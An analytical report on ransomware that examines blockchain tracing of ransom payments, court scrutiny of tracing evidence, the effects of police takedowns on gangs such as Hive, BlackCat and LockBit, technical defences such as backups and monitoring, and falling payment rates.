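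The number of addresses is a misleading measure of coverage. Locky, a group from 2016 and 2017 that gave each victim a new address, accounted for 7,037 of the 7,321 addresses but earned only $8.1 million. Most of the value came from 198 addresses that members of the public reported in the second half of 2021. The median payment was $1,176, and the largest, from the meat company JBS, was $11 million. A sample like this depends heavily on who chooses to report. The researchers thought the sample might overrepresent some gangs, such as NetWalker, for which they had more complete data.

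Cable and colleagues found many more ransom payments by studying the people who send them. Professional negotiators who pay ransoms for victims have less reason to hide where the money came from than attackers have to hide where it goes. Earlier research on leaked chats from the Conti gang found that more than 70% of the Conti payments it examined came from one unlabelled group of addresses. Cable and colleagues concluded that these addresses probably belonged to a negotiator and the trading desk that supplied the negotiator's coins.

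They then looked at every address this group had paid. They kept those that had received at least one bitcoin, in no more than five payments, and whose money had later gone to a known ransomware address or mingled with money from one. This produced 465 new addresses, which had received $401 million.

To find ransoms that other people had paid, the researchers followed money up to three steps from the known payments. They looked for nearby addresses that had received almost all their coins from reputable exchanges or the negotiator, and whose owners had split the money in round percentages, as developers and affiliates do. This added 256 addresses and $276 million. With the leasing groups already in Ransomwhere, the collection came to 1,013 addresses and $917 million, about nine times the value in the earlier study.

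A collection of this size can help connect one persona to another. Cable and colleagues compared where different gangs' money ended up and found considerable overlap among Conti, Ryuk, Black Basta, Royal, Karakurt and Akira. Other researchers had already suspected that these were partly the same people under new names. The overlap supports that suspicion but doesn't prove it, since unrelated gangs that hired the same money launderer might show similar overlap. They also found little overlap between REvil and LockBit, despite reports of ties between the two.

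The negotiator's addresses became inactive during 2023, after the Conti research appeared. The negotiator may have read it and changed methods, but the trading desk that may have handled the payments also closed that year, so the timing could be a coincidence. Either way, researchers could no longer find new ransoms by watching those addresses.

Castaño and colleagues used the attackers' own records. In May 2025, someone hacked LockBit, which had resumed business after the police takedown, and published the database behind its control panel. The records ran from 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025 and included 59,975 Bitcoin addresses, only 19 of which had ever received money.

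The researchers found 25 more addresses in LockBit's chats with victims, 19 of which had received payments. These payments totaled 6.77 bitcoins, or about $700,000 at the May 2025 price, a small sum for a group that had once taken hundreds of millions. Sixteen of the 19 addresses each sent between 19% and 20% of the money, which matches LockBit's advertised share, to a different address in the database.

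The rest presumably went to affiliates. About 26% of all the money reached exchanges almost immediately. In 11 cases the researchers could follow the remainder from the payment address, and in seven of these it ended up at two very large addresses that belonged to known exchanges. The researchers could not identify the account holders, but the exchanges might be able to. Even a practised gang was sending much of its income through businesses that police could serve with a warrant.

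### Evidence that does not come from money

Investigators also compare the software used in different attacks. In 2017 a Google researcher noticed that an early version of WannaCry shared code with tools from the Lazarus Group, hackers whom several governments link to North Korea. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

Shared code is weaker evidence when a developer leases the same program to dozens of affiliates, because it may identify the program but not the person who used it. Criminals also copy source code that others have leaked or shared, so similar programs don't necessarily have the same author.

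Attackers often give themselves away by reusing names and accounts. LockBit's leaked database listed 75 users. Castaño and colleagues compared their usernames with a list of affiliates made public after the 2024 takedown, and inferred that at least seven affiliates had returned. A similar username is only a lead, since anyone can register one. In one leaked chat, an affiliate arguing with a victim's negotiator mentioned that he had worked for another gang and revealed the name he had used on a hackers' forum. Investigators can search years of old posts under such a name for details that identify its owner.

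LockBit's own security was poor. The database stored passwords unencrypted, and some were as easy to guess as "Lockbit123". When a gang keeps records for dozens of affiliates, one intruder can expose everyone at once.

Insiders can also leak a gang's records. Conti's internal chats became public in February 2022, days after the gang announced its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The chats contained hundreds of Bitcoin addresses, without which Cable and colleagues might never have noticed the negotiator. Leaks can be forged, but researchers can check them against the blockchain. The regular 20% transfers from the addresses in LockBit's chats to those in its database are good evidence that the records were genuine, because a forger would have had to find suitable payments on the blockchain and invent negotiations to match.

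Police rarely disclose what informants tell them, so public accounts of investigations probably understate how much informants help. The United States has offered up to $10 million for information that leads to Khoroshev's arrest or conviction. A developer who leases out ransomware earns more, but more people might then be tempted by such an offer.

### How often is tracing wrong?

A trace is a series of inferences, any of which can be wrong. Addresses that appear together in a transaction may have different owners if several people combined their payments, or if a company is spending coins it holds for many customers. Misidentifying the change address can be worse. In the invented example, an investigator who took E for the change address would start following the seller's money and attributing it to the affiliate. The chance of an error also grows with each step. If each step had a 95%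 chance of being right, and the errors were independent, a five-step trace would be right only 77% of the time.

Published error rates are scarce. Cable and colleagues provide one by checking their 1,013 addresses against the records of a tracing company whose data they had not used to find them. They found that 94% of the addresses had sent at least some money to destinations the company considered high-risk. Only eight had sent most of their money to reputable businesses and were therefore suspected false positives. Those eight accounted for $3.6 million, or 0.4% of the total value.

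The real error rate could be higher. For another 51 addresses, the company's labels neither linked the money to crime nor cleared it. The company may also share some of the researchers' assumptions, and would then repeat their mistakes. Nobody has a complete list of real ransoms to check against. Errors seemed more common where the researchers had followed the money further. Six of the eight suspect addresses were among the 256 they found by moving outward from known payments, and two were among the 465 that the negotiator had paid directly. The study tested whether payments were ransoms, but not whether investigators had connected addresses to the right people.

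The most thorough argument over tracing in an American court concerned a mixer called Bitcoin Fog. Police arrested Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national, at Los Angeles airport in April 2021 and accused him of running it. According to L33tz and Baydakova, who reported on his appeal, the government said the service had processed close to $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million connected to online black markets. Sterlingov's lawyers tried to exclude expert testimony that relied on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software.

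Under the *Daubert* standard, American judges must decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear, based partly on whether anyone has tested the method and whether its error rate is known. Elizabeth Bisbee, an expert witness from Chainalysis, had testified that she was unaware of scientific evidence for Reactor's accuracy. The judge in Sterlingov's case still admitted the testimony in February 2024. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable.

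This ruling binds only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., but defendants elsewhere will probably find it harder to keep tracing evidence out. The ruling does not mean that tracing alone can prove who controlled a cryptocurrency address. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) explains that the prosecutors also had forum posts, an analysis of IP addresses and material that police had seized.

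Investigators can use weaker evidence earlier in a case. A search warrant application has to show only probable cause, and its evidence need not always meet the *Daubert* standard, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test*. This is reasonable when the warrant is for an exchange's records, since the records may show that the trace was wrong. People have less protection when a company acts on a trace without going to court. A customer whose exchange freezes his account because a tracing company mislabelled an address may never find out why.

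## What happens when police act against a gang?

Tracing can help police seize servers, freeze accounts and arrest suspects, and they have done all three against ransomware gangs. Most of the large operations damaged the gang they targeted, and a few ended it. But many of the criminals who worked for these gangs remained free to carry on elsewhere.

### CryptoLocker and Hive

CryptoLocker spread largely through Gameover Zeus, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Criminals used it mainly to steal bank passwords. The law firm Hunton gave estimates of 500,000 to one million computers infected with Gameover Zeus and 234,000 with CryptoLocker.

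The botnet's infected machines passed instructions to one another, so police could not disable it by shutting down a central server. In Operation Tovar, at the end of May 2014, police forces and security companies fed the machines false addresses so that they reported to servers the investigators controlled. The investigators also cut CryptoLocker off from the servers that supplied its encryption keys, without which it could not lock files even on machines it had already infected.

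In *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced the operation in June and charges against the botnet's alleged administrator, Evgeniy Bogachev. Bogachev remained in Russia, but CryptoLocker never recovered, and that summer security researchers gave victims a free way to unlock their files.

A rival called CryptoWall carried on with the same method. Between April 2014 and June 2015, the FBI received 992 complaints about it, with reported losses of more than $18 million. CryptoWall was already circulating before Operation Tovar, so the police did not cause its rise, but they removed its main competitor. Estimates of CryptoLocker's income vary so much that it is hard to tell whether victims as a group paid less afterwards. The law firm Alston & Bird quoted an estimate of more than $27 million in two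 months, while researchers who later recovered the gang's database of victims thought it had earned about $3 million in all.

Hive was a ransomware-as-a-service business that started in 2021. According to the US Justice Department, it attacked more than 1,500 victims and collected over $100 million. The FBI gained access to Hive's systems in July 2022 and kept it for seven months. Agents could watch attacks in progress and copy the decryption keys, which they gave to more than 300 victims who were under attack at the time and about 1,000 victims of earlier attacks. Some received a key within hours, according to the security company Intel 471.

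The Justice Department said this had spared victims $130 million in ransom. Hive had demanded that amount, but the real saving was smaller because some victims would have refused to pay and others would have bargained the price down.

Agents had to weigh each key they gave away against the risk of alerting Hive. After REvil's attack through Kaseya in 2021, the FBI had instead held back a working key for about three weeks while it planned an operation against the gang. REvil went offline before the operation began.

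American, German and Dutch police seized Hive's servers in January 2023, and its leak site never listed another victim. Police announced no arrests at the time, so the security firm Intel 471 expected the main members to return under another name. That autumn a gang called Hunters International appeared with very similar software. The gang said it had bought Hive's code and was a separate group.

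### BlackCat and LockBit

The FBI used an informant to get into BlackCat. According to a search warrant, the informant applied to become an affiliate, passed an interview with the gang and received a login to its control panel. In December 2023 the FBI seized several of BlackCat's websites and offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims. The Justice Department estimated that some of them avoided ransom demands totaling about $68 million.

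BlackCat regained its websites within hours, because anyone with the private key to a Tor address can control it, and both the FBI and the gang had copies. For a few days, each side kept replacing the other's page. The administrators then told affiliates that they could attack hospitals, which the gang's rules had prohibited, and offered them 90% of each ransom. Goldberg and Martin had agreed to keep 80% earlier that year, so the administrators were apparently worried about losing affiliates.

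In February 2024, American agencies warned that healthcare had been the most common sector among the nearly 70 victims BlackCat had listed since mid-December. They thought this was probably a response to the administrators' message. The same month, a BlackCat affiliate encrypted the systems of Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical bills and prescriptions for much of the United States. Its owner, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and later estimated that the attackers had exposed the data of about 190 million people.

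The affiliate said the administrators had kept the whole payment. In early March they posted a fake police seizure notice and disappeared. The stolen data remained in circulation, and another gang, RansomHub, threatened to publish it unless UnitedHealth paid again.

It is hard to know how far the FBI's operation contributed to the attack on Change Healthcare. The attacker used a stolen password to get in through a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity, and some criminal might well have found that page anyway. BlackCat affiliates had also attacked healthcare companies before December. But the operation left the administrators free, angry and short of affiliates, and they responded by removing a restriction on whom affiliates could attack. Seizing a gang's websites without arresting the people who run it risks provoking this kind of response.

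British, American and other police acted against LockBit in February 2024, after gaining access to its systems. Europol reported that they took down 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and arrested two people, one in Poland and one in Ukraine. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) also took over the leak site and used it to publish information about the gang. It kept the site's design, including the countdown clocks that LockBit had used to frighten victims. Affiliates who logged in found a message telling them that police had their details.

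These tactics were meant to make affiliates distrust LockBit. The gang had a new leak site running within a week, but the NCA warned that it was padding the site with old victims and other gangs' attacks. In May, when prosecutors named Khoroshev, the NCA reported that the number of active affiliates had dropped from 194 to 69 and that monthly LockBit attacks in the United Kingdom had fallen by 73%. The NCA was assessing its own operation, but other evidence supports its assessment. Chainalysis found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024, and the gang's leaked records from early 2025 showed very little income. LockBit was much smaller after the operation, but it was still in business and released a new version of its software in September 2025.

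### What followed 29 interventions

Individual cases can mislead because people tend to remember the dramatic ones. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues looked for a pattern across many cases. They used a list of 12,250 victims that 134 groups had named on leak sites by 4 March 2024. They then searched security companies' blogs for actions against each group and found 29 interventions, counting combined measures as one. These were arrests, sanctions, cryptocurrency freezes, releases of free decryption tools and leak site seizures.

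In 12 of the 29 cases, the gang had stopped or rebranded before the intervention. Sanctions were especially slow, and those against Conti came between six months and a year after it had shut down. Of the 17 gangs still active at the time of the intervention, 7 stopped, 8 continued and 2 rebranded.

| Intervention | Stopped | Continued | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of the leak site, alone or with other measures | 5 | 3 | 0 |
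| Arrests only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Free decryption tool only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Freezing cryptocurrency only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Seizing the leak site looks like the best method, although nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts whom Meurs and colleagues interviewed expected it to have only a symbolic effect. But this result comes from very few cases. If seizures made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still appear by chance about one time in nine.

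The count of gangs that stopped is also less reliable than it looks. Egregor appears twice, once for arrests and once for the seizure of its website six days later. The study counts DarkSide as stopped, although it also says that the gang rebranded as BlackMatter or BlackCat and that police may have had nothing to do with its website going down. The study says in one place that Hive stopped and in another that it rebranded. Cl0p and LockBit also appear more than once, so the 17 "groups" are 17 cases involving at most 14 gangs.

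Ransomware gangs also often disappear without police action. Meurs and colleagues cite a Chainalysis estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. To measure the effect of an intervention, researchers would need to know how many similar gangs would have stopped anyway. The study tested only whether the share of gangs that stopped after an intervention was greater than zero, which is weak evidence that police caused them to stop. Police were also more likely to act against gangs with many victims, and a gang at its peak is likely to decline at some point whatever police do.

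Meurs and colleagues also found that gangs that continued listed fewer victims afterwards in six of nine comparisons. The number rose in the other three, including both comparisons for Cl0p. The overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about one time in seven.

Even this probably overstates the effect, because the study compared total victims over periods of very different lengths. LockBit's total before the February 2024 operation covers more than a year and a half, while its total afterwards covers only two weeks. The table below converts four of the six falls into weekly rates, assuming that BlackCat began listing victims in December 2021, Black Basta in April 2022 and LockBit 3.0, the version then in use, in July 2022.

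| Gang and intervention | Victims before | Victims after | Per week before | Per week after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit 3.0, arrest of an affiliate, June 2023 | 902 | 691 | 18 | 18 |
| Black Basta, decryption tool, December 2023 | 382 | 42 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| BlackCat, seizure and decryption tool, December 2023 | 687 | 64 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| LockBit 3.0, seizure, decryption tool and arrests, February 2024 | 1,574 | 19 | 18 | 10 |

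Three of the four falls largely disappear, and only LockBit's rate after the seizure clearly dropped. The true drop was probably larger, since the NCA found old victims among the new listings. The data also end too early to show later damage. The study counts BlackCat as continuing, but its administrators fled within days after the data end.

Meurs and colleagues also tested whether gangs chose different kinds of victims after an intervention. They report a significant fall in the share of victims from technology-intensive industries. In their own figures, that share rises in seven of the nine comparisons, so the reported fall seems to be a mistake.

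A larger gap in the data is that leak sites show what happens to a brand but not where its affiliates go. The consultancy S-RM (2025) notes that Mikhail Matveev, whom Russian police arrested in November 2024, was wanted by the FBI for his part in both Hive and LockBit. An affiliate like him could lose access to Hive and attack through LockBit the next day. The study would count Hive as stopped and add his new victims to LockBit's total. Its conclusion that displacement was limited rests mainly on how few gangs publicly rebranded, so the study may have missed much of the movement of affiliates between gangs.

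Meurs and colleagues recommend that police act more often and on a smaller scale, and vary their methods so that gangs cannot prepare. This is sensible advice, especially if small operations are cheap, but the study did not compare frequent interventions with rare ones and had too few cases to do so.

### Judging an operation on more than one measure

Recording only whether a gang was stopped leaves out much of what an operation achieves. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures* proposes grading operations on four dimensions. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues wrote it for Virtual Routes, a European research organization, and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

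The first dimension is *severity*, or how badly the operation damages its target. *Scope* is how much of the criminal business the operation reaches. *Longevity and reversibility* covers how long the damage lasts and how easily the criminals can repair it. *Signalling value* is the message the operation sends to criminals, victims and other governments. The framework also separates effects on one gang from effects on ransomware as a whole.

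Smeets and colleagues applied the framework to operations against REvil, Hive, LockBit and Emotet, a botnet that delivered ransomware and other malware. They found that each operation had a different profile. Emotet shows why reversibility needs its own grade. Police took control of its servers in January 2021 and had it remove itself from infected machines, but its operators had rebuilt it by November.

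The dimensions also help explain the operations described above. The FBI's infiltration of Hive was severe because it took away income while the gang was still paying its costs, but it could not send a signal until agents revealed it. The seizure of LockBit's website was easy to reverse and probably did most of its damage through signalling. BlackCat's administrators could restore their websites almost at once, but they could not easily regain affiliates' confidence.

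Grading helps officials avoid mistaking publicity for results, one of the framework's aims, but they still need to use judgement. For example, an operation that quietly helps 300 victims may be better or worse than one that frightens away 125 affiliates, depending on what those affiliates do next.

### A better-measured comparison

Researchers know much more about takedowns of booters, which are websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters charge a few dollars a month, and their customers are often teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

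*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied an international campaign against booters. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest services, about half of those operating. Police seized another 13 in May 2023. The researchers hosted the police notice that replaced the seized pages, so they could count how many people still tried to visit. They also had three independent datasets recording millions of attacks.

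More than half of the sites seized in the first round came back at new addresses, typically within a day. All of those seized in the second round came back, typically within two days. But the new addresses received 80–90% less traffic than the old ones. Worldwide, DDoS attacks fell by 20–40% after the first seizures and hardly at all after the second. The overall effect lasted about six weeks at most.

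This study is valuable because it measured all attacks, including those by customers who had switched to another booter. If Vu and colleagues had looked only at the seized sites, the 80–90% fall in visitors would have seemed a great success. Leak-site studies of ransomware have this weakness because they don't measure all attacks.

Police also tried to make booter customers nervous. The NCA set up fake booters that collected registrations, then warned users that they were breaking the law. This may have a cumulative effect, since Vu and colleagues found signs in online discussions that users felt less safe and that some operators had quit. An earlier British campaign spent a few thousand pounds on search ads with a similar warning. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while they rose elsewhere, but the effect disappeared soon after the ads ended.

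Ransomware gangs could respond differently from booter services. A booter customer risks a few dollars on an unknown website, while a ransomware affiliate trusts a developer with his share of a ransom that may be millions of dollars. A ransomware gang should therefore take longer to rebuild its reputation, and LockBit's experience fits this. But ransomware is also much more profitable, which gives criminals more reason to try again. Warnings are also less likely to deter professional extortionists than booter customers, many of whom are minors who did not realize they were committing a crime.

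### The market since LockBit

LockBit carried out about a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks in 2023, according to the British government. No gang has since taken its place for long. Check Point counted 85 active groups in the third quarter of 2025, and the ten largest accounted for 56% of listed victims, down from 71% at the start of the year. Pogorelec reported that gangs were still multiplying in the third quarter of 2026.

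Some of this growth is displacement from gangs that police disrupted. SC Media reports that the number of victims on the Qilin gang's leak site started to rise after the operation against BlackCat. It almost doubled in February 2024, when police seized LockBit's servers. The timing does not prove that BlackCat and LockBit affiliates moved to Qilin, but affiliates who had lost their supplier needed a new one. Others seem to have begun working alone.

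Researchers at Google Cloud attribute the collapse or decline of LockBit, BlackCat, Black Basta and RansomHub to a mixture of police operations and quarrels among criminals. RansomHub, which had taken in many former affiliates of BlackCat and LockBit, went offline in April 2025 without any announced police action. Two established gangs, Qilin and Akira, gained from these failures.

Forums have fragmented as well. In January 2026 the FBI seized RAMP, a website where ransomware gangs recruited affiliates and bought access to networks. *The Post-RAMP Era* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, found that users had scattered among several sites, including an invitation-only one called T1erOne and a more open one called Rehub. It concluded that the seizure had damaged trust without reducing the underlying business. The seizure also made criminals harder to watch, because researchers and police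 now have to follow several forums.

Police operations since 2023 have probably both displaced affiliates to other gangs and reduced criminal income. If affiliates had only changed brands, total ransom payments should have recovered after each takedown. Payments did recover after the Hive takedown, reaching a record in 2023. But they fell in 2024, the year of the LockBit operation and BlackCat's collapse. They probably stayed flat in 2025 even though gangs claimed many more victims, so gangs now have to attack more organizations to make the same money.

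How much of this is due to police is unclear. Victims have also become better at restoring their systems, and Google Cloud lists improved security and recovery, along with police operations, among the likely reasons for falling profits. These causes can reinforce each other. Takedowns have produced many gangs with no record of keeping their promises, which gives victims less reason to pay them.

Reducing criminals' profits does not necessarily reduce harm to the public. A hospital that refuses to pay may still be without its computers for weeks. If gangs make up for smaller profits with more attacks, these outages could become more common while ransom payments stay flat.

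Fragmentation also reduces the value of acting against one gang. The Spanish and German operation against KillSec took place on 30 September 2026, according to Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026). Its three arrests could remove only a small part of the market, whereas the LockBit operation hit a gang with a quarter of it. Police in Ukraine made further arrests in November. Such arrests still matter because they take people out of the business, which seizing a website does not. Ukrainian police took part in six of the 29 interventions that Meurs and colleagues studied, although Ukraine is not among the ten countries with the most victims. Many suspects live there, and its police, unlike Russia's, work closely with other countries.

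Governments are also acting more often. Virtual Routes added 20 developments from July to September 2026 to its list of measures against ransomware. Meurs and colleagues found 29 interventions in about four years, though the two lists use different criteria. *Future Trajectories of Ransomware and Government Countermeasures* (Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible paths to 2029. One is a "persistent disruption equilibrium", and another is that criminals move on to other crimes.

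### Suppliers that many gangs share

Police have responded to fragmentation partly by targeting businesses that supply many gangs. Vu and colleagues explain why in their study of booters. Arresting one seller mainly helps its competitors, but those competitors often rely on the same few suppliers because large suppliers are cheaper and more convenient.

Taking down one gang raises costs for its affiliates until they find another gang, while taking down a common supplier raises the cost of an attempt, c, for everyone who used it. How much c rises depends on how quickly customers can find a replacement of similar price and quality.

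Operation Endgame is the largest effort of this kind. It began in May 2024, when police in several countries took down more than 100 servers behind programs that criminals use to install ransomware and other malicious software on victims' machines. Police returned to the operation repeatedly, and it was still running in November 2026. In 2025 they also used a customer database from one of these programs, Smokeloader, to find and question people who had paid for access to infected computers.

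Other operations in 2026 targeted services that helped gangs hide their activity and launder money. In May, European police took down First VPN Service, which hid where its users were connecting from. In July, the United States and the United Kingdom took coordinated action against the ransomware supply chain. The American sanctions covered the VPN service, its administrator and a man who sold "cryptors", tools that hide malicious software from security programs (SC Media (2026), in *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs*). In June, the FBI, Europol and other agencies seized the website of AudiA6, a service that laundered cryptocurrency for ransomware gangs, and arrested suspects (Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol*).

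Nobody has yet published a study of whether these supplier takedowns reduced ransomware attacks. The experience with RAMP and booters suggests that customers will find replacements, possibly within weeks. A laundering service may be harder to replace than a VPN, because a gang has to trust the launderer with its money, and police could control any new service.

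## Which defences work without catching anyone?

Police have to find a gang's servers, suppliers or members before they can act against it, but technical countermeasures also work against unidentified attackers. Most lower either the chance that an attack succeeds (s in the expected-profit formula) or the share of victims who pay (q).

### Stopping an attack before encryption

*Multi-factor login* requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the employee's phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough. The attacker who broke into Change Healthcare used a page without this protection. Much of the evidence for multi-factor login consists of cases like that one. Criminals have also found ways around the protection. DeGrazia mentions ready-made phishing kits that capture the second proof along with the password, in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*. Other attackers phone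 employees, pose as IT staff and ask for the code, as Krebs on Security (2026) describes. Deception of this kind is now the usual way in. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organizations that ransomware had hit, of which 26% traced the attack to a malicious email and 24% to phishing. Only 18% blamed a software flaw, which had been the most common cause in the previous three years.

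*Network separation* divides an organization's systems so that someone who controls a machine in one part cannot freely reach the rest. An affiliate who gets into a receptionist's laptop should not be able to encrypt the payroll server or delete the backups. The effect of separation is hard to measure because organizations that separate their networks carefully also tend to have good backups and monitoring.

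*Monitoring software*, which the industry calls endpoint detection and response, runs on each machine and looks for behaviour typical of an attack. A program that deletes backup copies and then rewrites thousands of files in a few minutes is probably ransomware, even if nobody has seen that program before. The software can stop it and disconnect the machine. *Ransomware and Artificial Intelligence* (Daengsi, Pornpongtechavanich and colleagues, 2026) summarized 27 earlier reviews and found that the most effective detectors combine this approach with inspection of a program's code. It also found that researchers lack good, varied data for testing detectors, so laboratory results may not hold in a real network, where attackers try to switch the software off first.

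The field data come from vendors. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases in the Sophos survey. Organizations with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attack before encryption 34% of the time, compared with 46% for larger ones. Sophos sells monitoring software, and the gap could equally reflect larger firms' bigger security staffs.

The fourth way to stop an attack early is to warn the victim. Attackers often spend hours or days inside a network before they steal or encrypt anything, according to CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Since late 2022, CISA has used that time to warn organizations that have an intruder. Its tips come from security researchers, internet companies and intelligence agencies, and it usually relays them the same day, sometimes within an hour. CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023 and more than 2,100 in 2024, for a total of 4,300 by August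 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

CISA estimates that the warnings prevented more than $9 billion in damage. That is about $2.1 million per warning, which looks high because the average includes warnings that arrived too late or that recipients mistook for a scam. The evidence from the program's first months is less impressive but firmer. Cybersecurity Dive reported that many of the first 60 organizations CISA warned in 2023 found and removed the intruder before any data was stolen or encrypted.

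The program was cheap but perhaps relied too much on one employee, David Stern, who sent all the notifications. He resigned in December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to move to another agency, and people familiar with the program doubted that the researchers who had trusted him would deal as readily with a successor. CISA said the program was continuing. Warnings also help only when attackers move slowly enough for victims to act. DeGrazia notes that some attackers gain control of a network's central accounts eight or nine minutes after breaking in. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that an attacker with hundreds of AI agents broke into at least 11 organizations in 26 seconds.

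### Recovering without the attacker's key

An affiliate who controls a network will delete every backup he can reach. He cannot reach an offline backup, because it sits on a disk or tape that is not connected to anything. An unalterable backup stays connected, but the storage system prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or erasing it for a fixed period. With either kind, the victim can wipe its machines and restore its files without buying a key.

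Restoring a large network can take weeks, and backups are sometimes incomplete, so Daengsi and colleagues stress testing them. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that fewer victims were paying because of better backups and monitoring software. Arete sees many attacks first-hand, but it sells help with them and gave no figures. In the Sophos survey, 48% of the organizations whose data attackers had encrypted still paid the ransom. Some presumably had no usable backup, while others may have paid to recover faster or to keep stolen data private.

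A victim without backups may be able to use a free decryption tool. Nobody knows a practical way to break the encryption in well-made ransomware, and only the attacker can supply the keys. But developers can make mistakes, such as generating keys in a predictable way, using the same key for every victim or leaving a copy on the victim's machine. VolkLocker, which appeared in 2025, had a flaw that let some victims unlock their files without paying, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. In other cases, police take the keys from a gang's servers, as they did with Hive. No More Ransom, a website that Europol, the Dutch police and security companies launched in 2016, collects free tools and helps victims find the right one.

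The Hive keys, which went to about 1,300 victims, are the best evidence that decryption helps people. Decryption seems less effective against gangs. In Meurs and colleagues' study of 29 interventions, none of the four gangs that faced only a free decryption tool shut down for good. Publishing a tool also alerts the ransomware's developer to the flaw it exploits, so researchers sometimes help victims privately instead. Such flaws may be getting more common, though. The Record reported that many of the small groups that have multiplied since the large takedowns use badly designed ransomware whose encryption these tools can reverse.

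### How many victims still pay?

The share of victims who pay has fallen, but estimates of the size of the fall differ. Chainalysis put the share at 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, about 63% in 2024 and about 28% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* and TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*.

Companies that negotiate for victims publish their own payment figures. Coveware, which belongs to a seller of backup software, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. GuidePoint's clients paid in just under 21% of its cases in the same quarter, down from 50% a year earlier.

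| Source | Cases | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | Payments traced worldwide, 2025 | About 28% |
| Coveware | Its own cases, third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% |
| GuidePoint | 29 of its own cases, third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% |
| Sophos | Surveyed victims whose data attackers encrypted, 2026 | 48% |

Sophos's figure looks high mainly because it leaves out attacks that failed to encrypt anything. If 56% of victims had data encrypted and 48% of those paid, then at least 27% of all victims in the survey paid, which is close to the other sources' figures.

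The negotiators' clients differ from typical victims because they have hired professionals, who often advise against paying. A small firm that pays quietly on the first day never appears in these data. GuidePoint's cases are skewed in other ways, since many of its clients have insurance and it tends to see severe attacks. The drop from 50% to 21% also rests on few cases, with 9 of 18 clients paying in one quarter and 6 of 29 in the other. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 18.

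The Qilin gang told an affiliate that only 2 in 20 deals ended in payment. The affiliate reported this in a forum post, translated by the security company Gurucul, in which he accused the gang of cheating him out of his share. A gang facing that accusation has an obvious reason to understate its income, but the affiliate did not seem to find the number absurd.

The sudden drop in the share of victims who paid, which Chainalysis reported for 2025, will probably shrink. Chainalysis called the 28% figure only a potential record low, and it is still finding payments from that year. Its first estimate for 2024 was "less than half", as CoinDesk (2025) reported, and a year later it had risen to about 63%. If the 2025 figure grows in the same proportion, it will reach 35% or more, which would still be a steep fall. The 2024 revision raised the dollar total by only about 10%, so the payments found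 late were mostly small, unless Chainalysis also changed its method.

False claims may also exaggerate the drop, because Chainalysis appears to compare the payments it finds with the number of attacks that gangs claim. Coveware's cases suggest a gentler decline. Its payment rate fell from 28% in early 2024 to 23% by the third quarter of 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025).

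### What made victims stop paying?

Backups improved over the same years in which police took down major gangs, regulators took more interest in payments, and victims learned that criminals break their promises. Overall payment rates therefore don't show how much each change affected whether victims paid, but attacks in which one of the changes could not have mattered give some idea of the effect of the others.

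The Cl0p gang's mass data thefts are the most useful example. Cl0p acquires a previously unknown flaw in software that many organizations use to store or send files, copies data from as many of those organizations as it can, and then extorts each one. It encrypts nothing in these campaigns, so good backups cannot explain why victims refuse to pay. The estimates below are from Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), except the last row, which is from GuidePoint.

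| Software attacked | Year | Organizations affected | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | Hundreds | Very few |
| Windchill | 2026 | About 71 named | None confirmed |

Cl0p's returns fell less steadily than the percentage of victims who paid. Even at a payment rate of 2.5%, the MOVEit campaign would have produced 50 to 75 paying victims, probably more than the Accellion campaign. Returns didn't collapse until the Cleo campaign.

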